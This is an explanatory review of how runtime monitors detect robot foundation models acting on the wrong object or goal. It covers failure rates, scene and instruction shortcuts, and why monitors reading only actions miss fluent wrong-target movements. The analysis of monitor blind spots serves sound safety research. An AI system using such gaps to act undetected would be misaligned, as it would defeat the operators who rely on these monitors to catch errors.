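# Detecting when a robot foundation model acts on the wrong object or goal

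## What is a wrong-target failure, and what does a runtime monitor do?

A wrong-target failure occurs when a robot acts on an object, destination or task other than the one the instruction named. For example, a robot asked for the red cup smoothly grasps and lifts the blue cup. The same movement would have counted as a success if the instruction had been to lift the blue cup. In an execution failure, the robot chooses the right target but misses, drops or misplaces it. For example, it reaches for the red cup and knocks it over.

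A runtime monitor is a program that watches the robot while it acts and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) point out that existing monitors predict whether the instructed task will fail and are not designed to flag a robot that competently carries out a forbidden task.

### From instruction to movement

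These robots run on a vision-language-action policy (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In robotics, a "policy" is whatever maps inputs to actions. The newsletter Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use VLAs.

A VLA works in a loop. It takes in the current camera images, the instruction and usually some numbers about the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. It outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements. The robot executes all of the chunk or, often, only its first part, then queries the policy again with new images. The loop repeats until the robot finishes the task or runs out of time, and one recorded attempt is called a rollout. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested its monitor,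 FIPER, on a block-sorting task in which the policy predicted eight movements and the robot carried out four before the next query. Chunks can be much longer. The VLAs that *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) ran on a real robot arm predict between 8 and 50 steps at a time.

VLAs also differ in how they produce the chunk. Some, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, represent movements as discrete tokens and predict them the way a language model predicts words. Diffusion models start from random numbers and remove the noise in steps until a usable chunk remains. Flow matching also starts from random numbers, but the network learns a velocity field that carries them to a chunk. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) describes flow matching as the current state of the art. Because both methods start randomly, the same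 images and instruction can yield different chunks, and some monitors measure how much those chunks differ.

### Kinds of wrong target

Wrong-target failures come in four kinds, which sometimes overlap:

- The robot takes the wrong object, as with the two cups.
- It takes the wrong copy of the right kind of object. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a robot that had to pick up the bowl next to a cookie box and grasped the bowl next to a ramekin.
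- It brings the right object to the wrong destination, for example by putting a pen to the right of a block when the instruction called for the left.
- It substitutes another task. Srivastava and Aqlan tried OpenVLA on instructions that recombined familiar objects and places in new ways. In one simulated rollout the instruction named the cream cheese, and the robot put the bowl on the stove, which was a task from its training.

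The last case also involves the wrong object, but the resemblance to a trained task suggests that the robot fell back on a routine it had learned. *APT* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors in identifying the task, such as starting the wrong subtask or switching at the wrong time, from errors about the target within the right task.

*FIT-MAC* pairs its bowl example with an execution failure, in which the system identified the correct bowl but the gripper repeatedly approached it without grasping it. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark with labelled robot failures, classes missed grasps, drops in transit and inaccurate placement as execution failures, and inappropriate targets, subgoals or ordering as planning failures. It has a third label for cases where annotators cannot tell which kind of failure occurred, for instance because something hid the decisive moment from the camera.

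Wrong-target failures are hardest to distinguish from poor execution when the robot has to place an object. Tien-Smith and colleagues accept a pen as "left of" the block if it ends up within three inches of the block and within 45 degrees of the leftward direction. A pen five inches to the left and a pen on the right both fail that test. The first looks like poor placement and the second like a wrong destination, although a clumsy release could produce either. Some failures belong to neither class. For example, a robot that never moves has not acted on any target.

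Tien-Smith and colleagues identify the kind of failure by testing the robot with two instructions. They first describe the target by its position, as the crushed can closest to a toy airplane. Then they reset the scene and ask for the crushed Coke can. If the robot takes the wrong can under the first instruction but succeeds under the second, it can evidently grasp the can, and the problem is working out which can the first instruction means.

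### Why the movement alone does not settle it

Whether a robot's action is correct depends on the action, the observation and the instruction together. If a blue cup is on the left of a table and a red cup is on the right, reaching left is correct for the instruction "lift the blue cup" but wrong for "lift the red cup". If the cups swap places, the same reach is correct for "lift the red cup".

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested a simulated arm that had to grasp whichever of up to five objects the instruction named. The grasping movement was the same for every instruction, and only the target varied. They counted separately how often the arm ended up holding the named object and how often it grasped anything. In most of the failures they inspected, the arm made smooth, confident grasping motions toward seemingly arbitrary places. An action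 monitor is a runtime monitor that reads only the movements the policy outputs. To judge such a grasp, it would also need the instruction and the location of the named object.

Srivastava and Aqlan define a wrong-target failure as completing a goal that the instruction does not allow, which a program can check. They use ten tasks that share one scene in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for testing VLAs. Each task has a condition that the simulator can verify, such as the bowl being on the stove. The executed goal of a rollout is the task whose condition first holds for five steps in a row, or until the episode ends. The instruction "do c" allows only c, while "do not do f" allows every outcome except f, including doing nothing.

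This method is clean, but it registers only completed goals. If a robot picks up the wrong bowl and never puts it anywhere, the method counts a stall. Human annotators who go by the object the robot approached would call that a wrong target, so the two methods can give different counts of wrong-target failures for the same rollouts.

### The monitor as a score and a threshold

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) use τₜ for the rollout so far, meaning all observations and actions up to time t. A monitor computes a score s(τₜ), which is higher the less the rollout resembles a successful one. It raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold λ.

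Their own monitor is a simple example. It uses the policy's internal activity to estimate what fraction of the task remains, then subtracts the fraction that would remain at that point in a successful rollout of average length. Suppose 40% of the usual time has passed, so 60% of the task should remain. If the monitor estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the monitor flags the rollout if that score is above the threshold.

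Researchers test monitors on rollouts whose outcome they already know. The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it does. If a robot fails 100 times and succeeds 900 times, and the monitor raises an alarm in 80 of the failures and 90 of the successes, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. More than half of its 170 alarms are false because successes are much more common than failures.

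Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successes that pass without an alarm, here (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 900 times out of 1,000, even though its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

All of these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successes score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC also depends on what is being compared. Bhardwaj and colleagues report 0.909 for their monitor when they compare whole rollouts by their highest score, and 0.788 when they compare single moments from the same simulated rollouts.

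Detection time is the time of the first alarm, usually given as a fraction of the longest allowed episode and averaged over the failures that the monitor caught. It means little on its own. On a real chair-pushing task, one of the older methods that Römer and colleagues compared with FIPER had a detection time of 0.00, the best possible, because it raised the alarm immediately on practically every rollout. Its balanced accuracy was 0.50. Römer and colleagues therefore propose a combined measure that gives less credit for a caught failure the later the alarm comes. This measure still doesn't show whether the alarm came before the gripper closed on the blue cup.

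Most published detection rates lump all failures together, which makes them hard to interpret without knowing the mix of failures. If 80 of a robot's 100 failures are dropping an object and 20 are picking up the wrong cup, a monitor that catches every drop and no wrong cup has a detection rate of 80%. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor with the opposite weakness. It checks which object the policy's attention falls on, and most of the failures it did not detect were ones in which the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it.

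### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold from past scores so that false alarms stay under a chosen rate, if new cases resemble the old ones. In the simplest version, an operator runs the robot until there are 99 successful rollouts and records the highest score the monitor gave at any step of each one, because a single step above the threshold is enough for an alarm. For a false-alarm target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of those 99 scores.

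This is because the highest score of a new successful rollout is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, which has a 5 in 100 chance. In general, with M successful rollouts and a target α, the threshold is the score at position (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The formula requires at least 19 rollouts for a 5% false-alarm target. Römer and colleagues had ten for each of their real-robot tasks. With ten, the threshold would have to be the 11th smallest score, which doesn't exist. More elaborate versions let the threshold vary during the rollout. *SAFE* (2025), a monitor that reads a VLA's internal features, does this and keeps the same bound on false alarms over the whole rollout.

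The guarantee assumes that the old and new rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration rollouts and continuous, independent scores, the true false-alarm rate varies between sets around 5%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

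Robots break exchangeability easily. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changed surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why the bound may not strictly hold in use. The FIPER experiments give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The target false-alarm rates were between 1% and 10%, but the two threshold types that carry a guarantee averaged 13% and 16% on successful rollouts. Most of the test rollouts used scenes the researchers had deliberately altered, which the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also used one set of rollouts both to train and to calibrate the monitor, which the guarantee strictly does not allow.

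Even where the guarantee holds, it bounds false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy it while raising an alarm in about 5% of rollouts, whether they succeeded or failed. Bounding misses would require calibrating on examples of failures. FIPER does not use such examples because failures can endanger a real robot and its surroundings, and because there are too many ways to fail.

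The mathematics is the same for any score, so what a monitor can catch depends on its input. Besides action monitors, there are perception-based monitors, which use camera images or data extracted from them, such as object outlines. Task-level monitors compare what is happening with the instruction or its expected steps, often using a vision-language model (VLM), which gives text answers to questions about images or video. A monitor that reads the policy's internals can also work at the task level if it compares what it finds there with the instruction.

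| Family | What the monitor reads | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The action chunks that the policy outputs | Disagreement among several chunks for the same moment (FIPER) |
| Scene | The camera image as a whole, or a numerical summary of it | Difference from the scenes in successful rollouts (FIPER's second score) |
| Objects | Positions or outlines of the objects and the gripper | Likely goal, given where the objects and gripper are (Srivastava and Aqlan) |
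| Policy internals | Attention or hidden states inside the VLA | Delay relative to normal progress (Bhardwaj and colleagues) |
| Video plus instruction | Camera images over time and the written instruction | A VLM's estimate of progress on the task |

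## How often do robot policies go for the wrong target, and why?

In studies that measure target choice separately from grasping skill, robots went for the wrong target in 4% to more than 80% of attempts. The rate depends on the policy, the task and, most of all, how much the test differs from the policy's training data.

Researchers have two main explanations for why policies go for the wrong target. In the scene shortcut, the policy performs the task it associates with the scene, whatever the instruction. In the instruction shortcut, the words trigger a memorised movement or location, even if the object is now somewhere else.

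### Counting wrong targets

*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy on 14 simulated household tasks whose instructions identify the target by its size, distance or position, such as the second largest toy on a desk. The policy follows the design of π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, but uses a different vision-language model. A rollout counts as a wrong target if the robot touches an object other than the target, or puts an object on the wrong side or in the wrong compartment. The count therefore includes accidental contact as well as deliberate reaches for the wrong object.

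In 469 rollouts with new scenes and reversed instructions (for example "farthest" instead of "closest"), the robot went for the wrong target in 38.2% and completed the task in 27.9%. In another 13.7% it headed for the right target but didn't finish. Wrong targets therefore made up just over half of all failures.

The wrong-target rate varied widely between tasks. It was 4.2% for placing a knife to one side of another object and 77.5% for putting a bowl on a named layer of a cabinet. The policy was right 15% of the time on the cabinet task, while guessing among the five possible layers would be right about 20% of the time.

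The policy did worse when the researchers kept a scene from training and changed only the instruction. It went for the wrong target in 70.0% of 700 such rollouts and succeeded in 10.0%. In one rollout, the instruction specified the largest food item, a box of oatmeal, but the robot reached for the bag of chips that had been the target in training.

Chen, Huang and colleagues then trained a version of the policy that also receives a copy of the camera image with a red dot on the correct target. The simulator supplies the dot's position, so the policy no longer has to work out which object the words mean. With the changed instructions, wrong targets fell from 70.0% to 43.9% and successes rose from 10.0% to 24.9%. In the new scenes, successes rose from 27.9% to 44.8%.

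Identifying the target was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it, since the policy still went elsewhere in more than 40% of rollouts even with the dot marking the target in the image. The dot did not help with the bowl, where success went from 15% to 10%, a difference of two rollouts out of 40.

A robot can have a low wrong-target rate because it rarely commits to any target. On the same new scenes, Chen, Huang and colleagues tested language models that write a program to control the robot. With programs by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, the robot went for the wrong target in about 23% of rollouts and succeeded in about half. Two small open models had wrong-target rates below 9%, but only because 83% to 87% of their rollouts ended before the robot had committed to any target.

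### Grasping something, but not the right thing

Emukpere and colleagues report three measures for a simulated arm that had to grasp a named object among several. They varied how much the objects' positions on the tabletop could change between rollouts, and retrained the policies for each setting. SmolVLA is a small VLA with 0.45 billion parameters. Each row of the results table covers 100 rollouts.

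| Policy and placement of objects | Held the named object at the end | Grasped anything at any point | Hand ended within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, each object within a 4 × 6 cm region | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, each object within a 12 × 16 cm region | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, anywhere on the 35 × 50 cm workspace | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5, each object within a 12 × 16 cm region | 10 | 11 | 60 |
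| π0.5, anywhere on the workspace | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| SmolVLA, objects in regions they occupied in training | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, objects in regions new to them | 0 | 31 | 2 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence about target choice. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training, and the researchers then tested it in the other two. The policy had practised with every object and region, but not these combinations. The arm grasped something in 31 rollouts but never ended up holding the named object.

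The other rows fit the paper's title, *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, less well. When objects could be anywhere, SmolVLA grasped nothing in 88 of 100 rollouts, so grasping had largely failed too. Training on 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 made no meaningful difference. With the 12 × 16 cm regions, the hand always ended near the named object, and most failures were missed grasps.

Better training can improve target choice, though not always in both directions. *APT* describes a method that trains the movement-producing part of the policy on images alone, then adds language. Its main results are success rates, which depend on both target choice and skill. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured target choice for APT and other policies by recording what the gripper first closed on, or first touched in tasks without a grasp. They used LIBERO-PRO, a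 version of LIBERO that moves the objects or changes the request.

The APT policy went for the right target more often than π0.5 when the request changed (50.1% of rollouts versus 44.6%), but less often when the objects moved (54.9% versus 62.6%). The two policies differ in more than this training step, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

### The scene shortcut

If a policy performs whatever task belongs to the scene, it should still work without an instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on the ordinary LIBERO tasks in *When Vision Overrides Language*. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of rollouts with an instruction and 69.1% without one. Without instructions, π0.5 completed 51.7% and its predecessor π0 completed 18.5%.

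The exception was LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks on which none of the three policies got above about 10%. These tasks share one scene, so a policy can't tell from the image which one to perform. In the other sets, the layout usually identifies the task.

Fang and colleagues wrote 50 counterfactual tasks, meaning new but feasible instructions for existing LIBERO scenes. They recorded whether the gripper touched the object in the new instruction and whether it touched the object of the original task. Both could happen in the same rollout. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of rollouts and the original one in 83.6%, and it completed the original task in 78.6%. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% and the original one in 65.6%, and it completed the original task in 60.9%.

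In the 15 tasks where the researchers removed the familiar object from the scene, the share of rollouts in which the robot touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, averaged over three policies. They conclude that the familiar object had been attracting the arm. This is plausible, but removing an object also leaves fewer wrong objects to touch, so even a robot that reached at random would improve somewhat.

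The researchers describe the problem with Bayes' rule. If a is the action, o the camera image and l the instruction, then

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

The first factor is how likely the action is given the image alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose there are two possible actions, and based on the image alone, the familiar one has a probability of 95% and the requested one 5%. The instruction then has to favour the requested action by more than 19 to 1 to make it the more likely of the two. Training on only one task in a scene does little to teach a policy to give the instruction that much weight.

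Their experiment on a real robot arm imitates this imbalance. For most scenes, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each alternative. One scene had three identical white cups, and most of the demonstrations used the middle one. The robot went for the correct cup in only 2 of 10 trials when asked for the left cup and 3 of 10 when asked for the right.

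### The instruction shortcut

A robot that goes to the wrong place may still be responding to the instruction. Suppose that in training, the soup was always on the left when the robot was asked for soup, and the butter was always on the right when it was asked for butter. The robot is then shown the usual soup scene, which has butter at the back, and asked for the butter. A policy using the scene shortcut goes left, as it always does in this scene. A policy using the instruction shortcut goes right, where the butter was in the butter demonstrations. A policy that finds the butter in the image goes to the back.

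Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on six policies, using five pairs of scenes and requests from LIBERO. The table gives the number of rollouts in which the gripper first closed at each place.

| Policy | Rollouts | Usual place for the scene's task | Usual place of the requested object | The requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
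| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Three policies moved according to the scene, while the three from Physical Intelligence mostly responded to the instruction by moving to a memorised place. Only π0.5 ever closed the gripper on the requested object, and it did so twice.

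They also swapped the requested object with another object and left the instruction unchanged. Both shortcuts predict the same error here, because the scene and the instruction are both associated with the requested object's original location. The five policies other than π0.5 went to that location in 796 of 800 rollouts and never closed on the requested object. π0.5 went there in 121 of 200 rollouts, but found the requested object in 42.

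To find out why π0.5 sometimes succeeded, the researchers looked at its attention, the mechanism by which one part of the network draws on another. When an object moved, the attention from its name in the instruction moved with it. Across nine objects, the image region showing the named object received 6.4 times as much of this attention as the average region. In π0, that region received less than average. The attention in π0.5 therefore pointed to the right object even though the arm usually went to the wrong place.

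In π0.5, the instruction can reach the part of the network that produces actions either directly from the words or through image features that have already taken the words into account. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time in the object-swap test. Their stricter count excludes cases where the moved object happened to stand at another task's usual place, which reduces the 42 correct reaches to 29. Blocking the route through the image reduced correct reaches from 29 to 0. Blocking the direct route increased them to 64, and successful rollouts rose from 15 to 81 out of 200.

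The two routes therefore steered the arm in different directions. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 rollouts with the direct route blocked, because the old and current places are the same there.

This also suggested a correction that needs no retraining. π0.5 generates movements with a velocity field v, as described for flow matching above. If v_g is the change in velocity due to the image route and v_d the change due to the direct route, the corrected velocity is

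v + 5·v_g − v_d.

On LIBERO-PRO's object tasks with moved objects, the correction raised the share of rollouts that reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%. It did not help when the target was a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw the model's attention to the right part of the image.

An instruction can also lead a robot to perform a whole task from its training. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, changed instructions or scenes in 381 rollouts of π0.5 and labelled what the robot did. It repeated the original task in 52% of rollouts, performed another task from its training in 15%, and combined parts of trained tasks in a few. It followed the change at least approximately in 27% and made no coherent movement in 4%. GR00T-N1.7, a policy from Nvidia, showed behaviour familiar from training in 73% of the same tests. A second annotator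 labelled 117 of the π0.5 rollouts and mostly agreed on which showed familiar behaviour (κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The robot adjusted its movement to what the camera showed, rather than replaying a recording, even while aiming at the wrong thing. If the target moved by 10 cm, the arm followed it. In all nine rollouts where the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted them, the arm tracked whichever object now occupied the usual position.

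Chen, Hou and colleagues tested whether the retrieved task can be identified from π0.5's internal state, using 45 rollouts in which the robot had switched to another trained task. They computed the policy's internal state for the same image with each of ten trained instructions, and ranked these states by their similarity to the state under the actual instruction. The task the robot performed ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases. Ranking the instructions by shared words alone put it first in 22, so the internal state carried information beyond the wording. Because the researchers selected only rollouts that went wrong, these figures don't measure how often the policy fails.

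They also tested whether changing the internal state would redirect the arm. Throughout each rollout, they replaced the state with the one from the start of a different task, while keeping the real scene and instruction. The arm ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none without the replacement. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the substituted state also contained an outdated image.

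### Where the explanations conflict

The evidence is most consistent for OpenVLA-OFT, which went to the scene's usual place every time in Zhang and colleagues' test and mostly performed the scene's original task in Fang and colleagues' test.

The two studies disagree about π0. Fang and colleagues found that π0 touched the original task's object in 63.0% of rollouts, which they attributed to the scene. In Zhang and colleagues' test, π0 never went to the scene's usual place. The studies' results for π0.5 conflict in the same way, but less sharply.

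The choice of instructions may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used instructions from the policy's training, and the policy had memorised a place to go for each one. Many of Fang and colleagues' instructions name objects that were only in the background during training or were absent from it. With no memorised movement for those words, the policy may act on the scene instead. A blank instruction is the extreme case. It shows that the scene alone can trigger a familiar task, but not that the policy will follow the scene when the instruction calls for something else.

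Counting how often a robot touches the wrong object may not show which shortcut it took, because the LIBERO object tasks have only two usual places for the requested object. If the soup and the butter both stood on the left in their own demonstrations, a robot asked for butter in the soup scene would go left and touch the soup under either shortcut.

π0.5 probably has both. On LIBERO-Goal, Chen, Hou and colleagues found that changed instructions often made it perform a different trained task, which the shared scene could not have selected. On LIBERO's long tasks it usually kept to the original one.

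Neither shortcut explains every wrong target. Emukpere and colleagues placed objects anywhere on the table in both training and testing, so the policies had no usual place to memorise, but they still failed to find the named object. *APT* reports that in real-robot trials in cluttered scenes, π0.5 often confused unfamiliar objects of similar colour, such as an eggplant and grapes. These look like failures to recognise or locate the object.

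Both shortcuts can arise from training data in which the same instruction always calls for nearly the same movement. Chen, Hou and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, using 400 demonstrations in each condition. When all 400 used one layout, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. Spreading the demonstrations over four layouts that required different reaches raised this to 30 of 40. Training on matched pairs of layouts together raised it to 35.

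### What this means for monitors

In many wrong-target failures, the policy performs a familiar behaviour well, so a monitor that checks for hesitation, jerky motion or unfamiliar movements may miss them. This can happen even when the object is in a slightly different position from training, because the arm adjusts smoothly.

This is not always true. In the multi-object picking study, the gripper often closed on nothing, which shows that something went wrong whatever the instruction was. A benchmark that records a wrong target at the first touch, as BEHAVIOR-Spatial does for its reaching tasks, also doesn't measure how fluent the movement was.

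In experiments with π0.5, the policy's attention from the object's name was often on the right object while the arm went to the wrong one, so a monitor that checked only this attention would miss the error. The internal state that the policy's action part uses was more informative about the task the robot actually performed.

### How far the rates depend on the test

Researchers built nearly all of these tests to provoke wrong-target errors, so the rates do not measure how often a robot would make them in ordinary use. In the unmodified LIBERO tasks, π0.5 fails in only about 3% of rollouts, so its wrong-target rate there cannot be higher than that. In the counterfactual tasks, it touched the original task's object in 65.6% of rollouts. The 87 generated instructions in the OGAM study also fall outside normal use. An attacker could provoke wrong-target errors deliberately.

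The size of the change also matters. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO-Goal by less than 20 cm, π0.5 reached all of them. It reached 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 cm and 24% of those moved further.

Results can differ widely even on the same benchmark. With changed requests on three LIBERO-PRO task sets, π0.5 succeeded in under 1% of rollouts on average in *APT*, 29.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and 28.4% in Chen, Hou and colleagues' tests. Chen, Hou and colleagues corrected how the benchmark's software delivers instructions to the policy, which may explain part of the gap. The studies may also have used differently fine-tuned versions of π0.5.

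## Why can a monitor that reads only the robot's actions miss a wrong target?

An action monitor does not receive the instruction, so it misses a wrong target when the movement looks like a correct one. The main studies of action monitors either combine results for all failures or cover other kinds of failure. This limitation is therefore inferred from the monitor's inputs, with support from results for similar failures.

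### Same movements, same score

Suppose a robot lifts the blue cup with exactly the same commands in two rollouts, but the instruction is "lift the blue cup" in one and "lift the red cup" in the other. An action monitor computes its score from the commands alone, so both rollouts get the same score, and the monitor flags both or neither at any threshold.

Real rollouts never match exactly, so the general argument compares distributions. Let A be all the commands in a rollout, with score s(A) and threshold λ as before. If the commands have the same distribution whether the robot lifts the blue cup correctly or by mistake, then

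P(s(A) > λ | mistaken lift of the blue cup) = P(s(A) > λ | correct lift of the blue cup).

The left side is the detection rate for this mistake, and the right side is the false-alarm rate on the blue-cup task. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the detection rate is also 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both equally, so the AUROC is 0.5. The equation holds for every function s, so a larger network or more training data would not help.

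An operator often uses one threshold for many tasks, so the 5% false-alarm rate is an average across them. The chance of catching a mistaken action equals the false-alarm rate for the task the robot actually performed. If that rate is 9% for lifting the blue cup and 1% for lifting the red cup, the monitor catches 9% of mistaken lifts of the blue cup and 1% of mistaken lifts of the red one.

A similar limit applies if the two distributions differ slightly. Let d be their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most d. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and d = 0.1, no action monitor could catch more than 15% of these mistakes.

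### When the movement does reveal the mistake

A monitor that reads only actions can miss a wrong target when the robot's movements look like correct ones, as they often do when a policy falls back on a familiar task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that, given random letters instead of an instruction, moved almost exactly as it did when asked to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the dressing's usual place and closed its gripper on air.

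*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to open the top drawer of a cabinet but made a placing movement near a plate. In another rollout, the robot failed to grasp a bowl and moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. A sensor in the gripper could detect that it was empty, but the robot's commands would look like those of a normal delivery.

A memorised movement might even be smoother than the average correct one. The detection rate would then be lower than the false-alarm rate.

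Other wrong-target failures do affect the commands. If the policy aims successive action chunks at different cups, the arm may hesitate or reverse direction. If the policy moves the arm toward a place it rarely visited in training, the movements may become unsteady. In both cases the monitor detects only the unsteady motion, so it would miss the same mistake if the arm moved smoothly.

A monitor could also compare the commands with a reference movement for the requested task. If the red cup always stands on the right, a reach to the left is evidence of a mistake. But this monitor needs the instruction to choose the reference, so it no longer reads only the robot's actions.

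### Speed limits, jerk and reversals

The simplest action monitors check whether the commands are physically reasonable. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested a set of such checks called SafeContract, which limits the position and speed of each joint and adjusts any command that exceeds a limit. The limits come from demonstrations. For example, each joint's speed limit is the 99th percentile of the changes between consecutive commands.

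SafeContract also computes several measures over a whole episode. These include jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes, and the reversal rate, which is how often the commands change direction, counted across all joints and time steps. They also include the similarity of consecutive changes in the commands and the number of steps in which the robot barely moves.

Gupta tested three policies in simulation, running 450 episodes with the limits and 450 without. In each set of 450, VQ-BeT, which selects movements from a learned set of discrete codes, and Diffusion Policy each ran 200 episodes of PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline. ACT, which predicts action chunks, ran the other 50, passing a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total. The limits did not significantly change the success rates.

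The AUROC figures come from a smaller set of 100 episodes for each PushT policy and 50 for ACT:

| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Steps with almost no movement | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The reversal rate was the only one of these measures that worked well for all three policies. Gupta interprets frequent reversals as a sign that the policy is oscillating instead of making progress. Speed violations predicted failure poorly, even though Gupta describes speed checks as the most common safety mechanism in code for running VLAs. For Diffusion Policy, speed violations were slightly more common in successful episodes, which Gupta attributes to larger and more confident movements.

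These results don't measure how well the checks detect wrong targets. Despite the paper's title, none of the three policies takes a language instruction. Each task also has only one object to move, so the robot cannot choose the wrong one. Gupta acknowledges as a limitation that a monitor that reads only actions cannot detect a valid movement toward the wrong target. This claim rests on the same reasoning as the two-cups example rather than on an experiment.

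Given their high AUROC, reversals could still help detect when a language-driven robot wavers between two cups. But a robot that moves directly to the blue cup would make few reversals even if the user had requested the other one.

### Consistency between successive plans

Another approach is to check whether the policy keeps changing its plan. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) developed such a test, called STAC, for policies that sample action chunks. It is one half of Sentinel, the monitor they present in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*.

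In most of their tasks, the policy predicts 16 actions and the robot executes four before the next query. The last 12 actions of the old chunk therefore cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one. STAC works in four steps:

1. At each query, it samples a batch of chunks from the policy, 32 or 256 depending on the task.
2. It takes the parts of the old and new batches that cover the same moments and measures the distance between their distributions.
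3. It adds this distance to the total for the rollout so far.
4. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful rollouts.

Comparing distributions matters because a policy may have several good options. If it can go around an obstacle on either side, and half the chunks in each batch go left and half go right, two chunks drawn at random will disagree half the time even though the distribution hasn't changed.

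One of the distances Agia and colleagues use, the maximum mean discrepancy, handles this case. If a and a′ are chunks from the old batch and b and b′ are chunks from the new one, the distance is

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)],

where E is an average and k is a similarity between 0 and 1. If left and right chunks have a similarity of about 0 and chunks on the same side about 1, every average in the obstacle example is 0.5. The distance is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If all the old chunks went left and all the new ones went right, it would be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

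Now suppose that every chunk in both batches heads for the blue cup. The distance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, the lowest possible value, even if the user asked for the red cup. STAC measures whether the policy sticks to its plan, so it can miss a wrong target that the policy pursues consistently.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on tasks with different kinds of failure. Close Box and Cover Object are simulated tasks with two robots, and Push Chair uses a real robot.

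| Test | Failures caught | Successes passed without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | 99% | 94% |
| Close Box, mainly steady failures | 65% | 97% |
| Cover Object, mainly steady failures | 12% | 93% |
| Push Chair, 10 failures and 10 successes | 80% | 90% |

In the Cover Object task, the robots had to cover a box with a cloth. The researchers placed the box outside the range of positions in the training data, and the policy usually released the cloth before reaching the box. STAC caught 12% of the failures and raised false alarms on 7% of the successes, so it did little better than random alarms.

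Other scores based on actions did no better on this task. Two versions of STAC that used other distance measures each caught 6% of failures, and a simpler comparison of individual chunks caught 9%. A score based on the variation among chunks sampled at the same moment caught none and raised false alarms on 23% of successes.

In the Cover Object failures, the robots moved the correct cloth toward the correct box but let go too early, so they didn't choose the wrong target as in the two-cups example. These failures still resemble wrong-target failures because the policy moved steadily while doing the wrong thing. Agia and colleagues group them with confidently placing an object in the wrong location, and use a vision-language model instead of STAC to detect this category of failure.

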